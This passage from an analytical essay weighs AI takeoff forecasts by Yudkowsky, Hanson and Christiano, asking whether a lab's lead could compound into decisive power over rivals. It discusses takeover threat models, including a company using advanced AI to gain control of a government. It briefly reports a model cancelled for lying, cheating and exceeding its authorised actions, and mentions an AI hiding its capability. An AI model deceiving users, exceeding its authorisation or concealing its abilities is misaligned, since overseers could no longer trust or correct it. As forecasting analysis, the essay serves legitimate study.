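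Spillover between laboratories changes this result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.8 there and 0.3 at the other. Alone, each laboratory's gains would fade. But if both gain 1, each gains 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 in the next cycle, so their gains grow. If only one gains 1, it gains 0.8 in the next cycle and its rival gains 0.3, so the difference between their gains falls from 1 to 0.5. Spillover can therefore start an intelligence explosion across the industry while shrinking any one laboratory's lead.

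Burtsev simulated three imaginary research worlds.

| World | Research effort | Transfer between rivals | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | weak | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | strong | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | uneven | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed world, the gap between laboratories widens gradually. In the open world, AI goes from human level to superintelligence fastest, even though total research effort is lowest and no laboratory could sustain the loop alone. Burtsev chose the parameters as illustrations, without direct measurements of a, χ or σ, and says the results are not forecasts. The three worlds also have development cycles of different lengths, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

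### Whether any gap grew in 2026

A proper test of whether a lead widens would compare the leader and follower, including their internal models, on the same scale over several development cycles in which AI did most of the research. A growing gap in capability would support the claim, provided the leader wasn't simply buying more chips than its rival. If research sped up greatly and the gap stayed the same or shrank, that would be evidence against it. Showing that the leader's progress had sped up wouldn't be enough, because the follower's might have sped up just as much.

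The public data for 2026 show no growing gap between the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's index at the end of August, and Parekh still gave them the same score in late November. The gap between open-weight models and the leader hardly changed either. In October, Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* described Anthropic as having edged ahead earlier in the year and OpenAI as now close behind by some measures.

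If AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as much as METR found, the lack of a gap between the two companies needs explaining. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had the top model for most of the time until June, so Anthropic first had to catch up. OpenAI was also getting more help from AI in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. These figures measure something different from METR's, so comparing them can't show which company was speeding up more.

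A real difference in pace could also take a while to show on the index. If one company improved by 28 points a year and another by 20, the gap between them would grow by two points each quarter, but each score is uncertain by about three points either way. If the errors are independent, a gap that started at zero would need about half a year to stand out. It could take longer if the fastest progress were in internal models, as it may have been at Anthropic.

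The simplest version of the widening claim, that any substantial lead tends to grow, has *failed* so far. GPT-4 was ahead for almost a year before rivals caught up. The version that depends on AI doing the research is *partly triggered*, because AI does some of the research but people still direct it. No public gap has widened under those conditions, which is mild evidence against the claim.

### From a lead in capability to power over rivals

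Even a large gap in test scores would not by itself let a company or country dominate the others. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to turn the lead into dominance by inventing weapons. Amadori and colleagues list missile defenses that could stop a nuclear attack, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and huge coordinated drone swarms. They quote Aschenbrenner's view that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

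Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that reaching AGI first would give a project a decisive lead. If AI capability came in numbered levels, they argue, a level 30 system might well defeat a level 15 system but wouldn't necessarily defeat a level 29 system. If progress is fairly continuous, followers will have systems only slightly worse than the leader's. The leader would also need to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and would probably have to manufacture many new weapons, which could take longer if robotics progresses slowly.

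Nuclear deterrence might be less secure than this suggests. Missile submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. Its technology would be about 50 years beyond what the newest planned American missile submarines were expected to face by the end of their service. But a leader would still have to build the sensors and use them well. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told the authors that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

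The submarine example also shows how much progress would have to accelerate for a short lead to be decisive. At twice the old pace, the rate METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a three-month lead would equal six months of ordinary progress. At ten times the old pace, it would equal two and a half years. For it to equal Kokotajlo's 30 years, progress would have to be 120 times as fast, and that would have to be progress in military technology, not just in AI.

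Kokotajlo's 30-year figure also came from comparing great powers. A company starts with no army, so it would need a much larger advantage to win a war. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but did not think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied in his review that he was imagining a company taking control of the US government, not fighting it. The company would use advanced technology for lobbying and activism, perhaps with some underhanded methods. On that view, nuclear weapons offer little protection, because the company would gain control of them along with the government.

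Rivals could also act before the lead became decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that feared domination to consider stealing the leader's model, sabotaging its data centers or even bombing them. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only level five would keep out a determined major power. The rival would have to notice in time and be willing to risk a war. A takeoff lasting several years would almost certainly leave enough time, but one lasting weeks might not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might improve the leader's defenses and that none of their points is conclusive.

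Their final objection is that an intelligence explosion would make the leading AI harder for anyone to control. This is a good argument against a country racing to build such a system, and such races are their main subject. It is less relevant to the classical forecast, in which the AI itself could dominate.

The claim that a wide gap brings unchecked power is *untriggered*, because nobody has had a wide gap. A direct test would be catastrophic if the claim were true, but contests between models could provide partial evidence. Defenders with an older model could try to protect a network from attackers with a newer one, to show how far apart the models must be before the defense fails. Exercises could also test whether the newer model's owner could find a rival's submarines or disable its command systems. An advantage in one of these areas would not be decisive if the rival could still retaliate.

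### When a company stops on purpose

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways but did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do or tell users what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. OpenAI gave no new release date.

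Decisions like this can make it hard to test whether leads grow. In the example of the accelerating projects, the leader might stop all development in month 21, when it is twice as able as its rival. If the rival continues, it catches up three months later, and someone who knew only the scores might conclude that leads don't compound. If both projects stop for those three months, the leader stays twice as able, which could look like evidence that leads are stable. Neither case shows what would have happened to the gap in month 23 if neither project had stopped.

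Similarly, if an engineer forecast that a heavy truck would bring down a bridge, and the authorities closed the bridge before the truck arrived, the forecast would remain untested. The closure would refute only a prediction that the bridge would collapse whatever anyone did.

Cancelling a release is much milder than stopping development. If a company kept using the cancelled model for its own research, the model could still help build its successor. Only the company's public score would be lower, and a rival would look further ahead than it was.

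The wider slowdown of 2026 was also partial. In September Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to the Indian Express. *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that the companies kept launching products, including a new Claude model on October 7. Anthropic also finished training its internal Model 4 in September or October.

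These interventions came too late to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI were level in August. They could affect data from the autumn onward, but anyone who uses them to explain why no gap appeared should be able to say which company slowed down, for how long, and how large a gap they would otherwise have expected.

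## How the opposing forecasts fared under the same test

Hanson and Christiano both expected many projects to stay fairly close together while AI became very powerful. Their forecasts, like the classical ones, can fail, hold or remain untested.

### Hanson's premises

Near the end of his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that historical trends suggest watching for a jump to economic growth 100 to 1,000 times faster, sometime in the next century, with a transition lasting several years. Yudkowsky described Hanson's world as an economy that doubles every month instead of every sixteen years, which is 192 times as fast. They disagreed mostly about whether a single project would capture that growth.

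Hanson described conditions under which the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. A large community of developers would have real customers, mostly follow common standards, and share what their systems know. AI would improve mainly by accumulating more of this shared content, and architecture would matter little. A series of deep architectural insights could still put one project far ahead, but he thought the series would have to be long. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he considered "nowhere near enough".

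| Hanson's premise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI designs converge | Held |
| Advances spread to rivals | Mixed |
| Compute and content matter more than architecture | Held on compute, mixed on content |
| Brain emulation is slightly likelier to come first | Partly triggered, with the evidence against it |
| Cyc is a promising route to AI | Failed |
| Very fast growth is spread over the whole economy | Untriggered |

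His first premise held up best, since AI designs later converged on the transformer. The evidence for the second is mixed. Methods have spread within months, but the knowledge inside trained models has spread much less easily, and companies now publish less.

Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. That fairly describes much of what happened from 2012 on. His view on content is harder to judge, because better training data accounts for most of the recent gains in small models, but the largest single gain in efficiency came from replacing one architecture with another.

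Hanson's idea of content also included Cyc, a database of facts that Douglas Lenat's team had been entering by hand since 1984. Someone records that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers, and a program then draws logical conclusions from millions of such links. Hanson admired the project's size and expected serious AI efforts to import its knowledge. He also thought AI that could use Cyc should be feasible well before AI that could use ordinary human writing.

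Yudkowsky proposed testing such systems by replacing all their English names with meaningless symbols and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would show no knowledge of the real world, except perhaps how to count. Cyc has since grown to about 25 million statements and still has paying customers, but the leading language models were trained on ordinary writing and did not need Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or used the wrong format.

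The emulation premise holds that a working copy of a human brain will arrive before human-level AI. Neither exists yet, but calling the premise untested would be too generous, because AI has advanced enormously since 2008 while emulation looks about as distant as it did then. Hanson thought emulation was only slightly more likely to come first, so this should reduce his credibility only a little.

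Most of his conditions for close rivalry were met, and the rivals stayed close. The exception was his condition that architecture have only a minor influence, which did not hold. The biggest architectural idea may have failed to produce a runaway leader mainly because Google published it.

### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI progress would accelerate continuously rather than through a breakthrough within a small group. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will build it first. He therefore expected very powerful AI to transform the world before anyone had incredibly powerful AI.

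Christiano made his forecast testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of about 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19 percent a year.

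Suppose output grows by 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent over four successive years, then doubles in the fifth. It rises 2.35-fold in the first four years, so Christiano's forecast is correct. If growth is instead 3, 4, 8 and 25 percent before the doubling, output rises only 1.45-fold, and the forecast is wrong. The first case is still very abrupt by ordinary standards. Christiano called it a slow takeoff, but Bostrom would call a transition of a few years moderate.

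AI Impacts looked for earlier times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found candidates only in the distant past, such as between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, for which estimates of world output are very rough. Even Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The test is *untriggered* because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annual revenue of about $150 billion, or roughly a tenth of a percent of world output.

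His forecast could now fail even if AI improves smoothly, because the economy might not have time to use the intermediate versions. If output first doubled within a single year in 2029, the forecast requires that it also doubled over 2025 to 2028. Growth was about 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, so it would need to average 37 percent in 2027 and 2028. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years should therefore expect the forecast to fail.

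Yudkowsky similarly objected that governments might take so long to approve imperfect AI products that AI destroys the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide how capable it was. In either case, the economic figures could show a sudden break even if progress in the laboratory was smooth.

Other parts of Christiano's view can already be judged. He expected people to see advanced AI coming and invest heavily in it, which has held. He also expected a crowded, well-funded field to advance without one project jumping years ahead, which has held for general capability since 2020.

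Yudkowsky's favorite counterexamples were sudden jumps outside AI. Chimpanzees and humans have brains with much the same design, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities once they began to matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his answer with a company that forgets to have a sales department for years. Its sales leap when it opens one, but a company that cares about profit would not have missed such an easy gain for so long.

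DeepMind's Go programs are a more recent example. In his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky, Christiano calculated that the 2017 successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Progress before that had been about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and for the scale exaggerating the gain, Christiano's best guess was that the program had arrived about ten years early. He attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go before.

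Neglect is a reasonable explanation in both cases, and it fits the steadier progress of language models since companies began spending billions on them. But it is easy to apply after the fact, because almost any field can look neglected once its progress has jumped. AI Impacts found ten large, well-supported jumps across 38 technology trends. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the share is weak evidence of how common jumps are.

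Christiano also expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this well. Yudkowsky did not deny that there would be a mediocre period, but thought it might last only a month or even an hour. A nuclear pile illustrates how a small change could end such a period quickly. If each neutron leads to 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds. The mediocre period at Anthropic has lasted at least a year, longer than Yudkowsky suggested, though nobody knows how quickly it will end.

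### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for pre-university students with six problems worth seven points each. About 8 percent of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more. In his own account, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance of a gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. Forecasters on the website Metaculus also gave about 8 percent.

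Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported Google DeepMind's result. OpenAI had announced its own two days earlier, as Willison (2025) noted in a blog post with the same title. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

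*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a public prediction market, shows some confusion about the exact terms, mainly over whether the AI had to exist by the end of 2025 or before that year's contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky therefore won, but by a modest amount. A standard way to score two forecasters is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened:

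log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If AI had not won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit doubles the weight an observer gives Yudkowsky relative to Christiano, if the observer started with no other evidence about them. Christiano later added that neither had thought very carefully about the question, so a smaller change would be reasonable. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely.

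His forecast about the hardest problem did better. Under a rule he had set in advance, the hardest problem was usually the sixth, and neither company solved the sixth problem in 2025.

Before the result, Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. That implies he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it was not. He planned a somewhat smaller change if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving.

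Christiano's general picture held up better than his probability. He was wrong about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but no single project surprised everyone else. Google DeepMind had reached the silver standard a year before AI reached gold, and in 2025 two competing companies got the same gold score within days. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, since a much harder last problem would stop several systems at exactly 35 points.

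### Scoring the 2008 debate

The fullest published scoring of Hanson against Yudkowsky is a long review from 2023. To avoid picking especially good or bad predictions, the reviewer used only the 700-page collection of their debate and later texts, and looked for claims on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each claim, the reviewer asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky.

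| Question | Reviewer's call |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI design help others? | Hanson |
| Does compute matter as much as better algorithms? | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Too unclear to call |
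| Do simple designs work across many fields? | Too unclear to call |
| Will a few insights be enough? | Depends on the reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though weighting the questions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The reviewer also credited Hanson's method of relying on ideas from economics with a record of successful predictions. Yudkowsky's predictions about compute, which he based on brain sizes and human evolution, mostly failed.

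Whether AI would need accumulated human knowledge was hard to judge because the evidence differed by type of AI. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view that centuries of human skill could be discarded. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to do such things. DeepMind's later StarCraft program needed human games to get started, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

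Several readers disagreed with the reviewer's calls. Christiano sided with Yudkowsky on the question of sharing learned knowledge, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing anything from the old ones. He sided with Hanson on accumulated human knowledge, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating people. He also thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions.

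These objections matter because the score is close. Hanson wins three of the five clear calls. If the one about learned knowledge goes to Yudkowsky instead, he leads three to two, and adding Christiano's other call for Hanson then ties them at three each. A simple count therefore can't establish which man had the better record.

Another reader thought the review had been too kind to Hanson by counting the success of deep learning in his favor. His admiration for Cyc suggests that he expected intelligence to require many separately built skills, whereas a language model acquires most of its skills from one training process. Yudkowsky similarly complained that Hanson didn't expect something like GPT-3 to exist, though Yudkowsky hadn't clearly predicted such a system himself.

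One reader challenged the forecast about compute with a thought experiment. The reader argued that researchers given modern AI chips in 2008 might have invented today's methods only a little sooner, while researchers given today's papers could have got far with the computers they had. This is a good objection to the view that compute alone explains AI progress, but it probably overstates how much the papers would have helped, since the transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments.

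One commenter took the disagreement itself as the main finding. The commenter wrote that making statements people will later read as correct predictions is "the skill of astrologers" and a different skill from forecasting. If people still argue about how a prediction turned out after the evidence is in, it was probably too vague, and this applies to both men's predictions. Extracting clear claims from 700 pages was so painful that the reviewer advised readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great record without pointing to specific predictions.

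### Why an early score may not carry over

Hanson and Christiano had an advantage in this comparison. They expected AI to develop through competition among many projects, much as other technologies have, so every year of ordinary competition matches their forecast. Yudkowsky's most important claim is about a break from that pattern. Until such a break happens, people can test only what he predicted about the years before it.

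Christiano found this frustrating and kept asking Yudkowsky for a prediction that would come true before the end and show that AI was different. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for predictions about global warming at the time of *Homo erectus*. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could risk being strikingly wrong, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

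Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet about economic growth, but Yudkowsky could have collected only when a takeoff was so close that there was clearly no time left for four years of fast growth. Money won then would have been of little use to him.

A forecaster who predicts that things will continue as before has a similar advantage in most fields. In Tetlock's study, a rule that always predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert. Such a rule is useful in ordinary years, but it misses every turning point, and no one can tell from its good record that a miss is coming.

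Hanson's forecast was better than that rule, because he predicted that AI designs would converge at a time when they were not converging. This is a reason to trust his economic reasoning for as long as companies develop AI with staff, customers and suppliers. If AI took over most of the research, people might no longer be the main limit on how fast a company moves, and many of the regularities he relied on come from economies in which they were. Those regularities might still hold, because chips, experiments and customers would remain scarce. His success so far can't show whether they would, because it came from a period in which people did most of the work.

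The same caution applies only partly to Yudkowsky's forecasts. His claims about computing power and about a small team working unnoticed concerned the period before takeoff, and they did badly. Anyone who expected a sudden takeoff because of those claims should now be less confident in it, but Hanson's better score is much weaker evidence against the argument that an AI that improves itself might cross a threshold.
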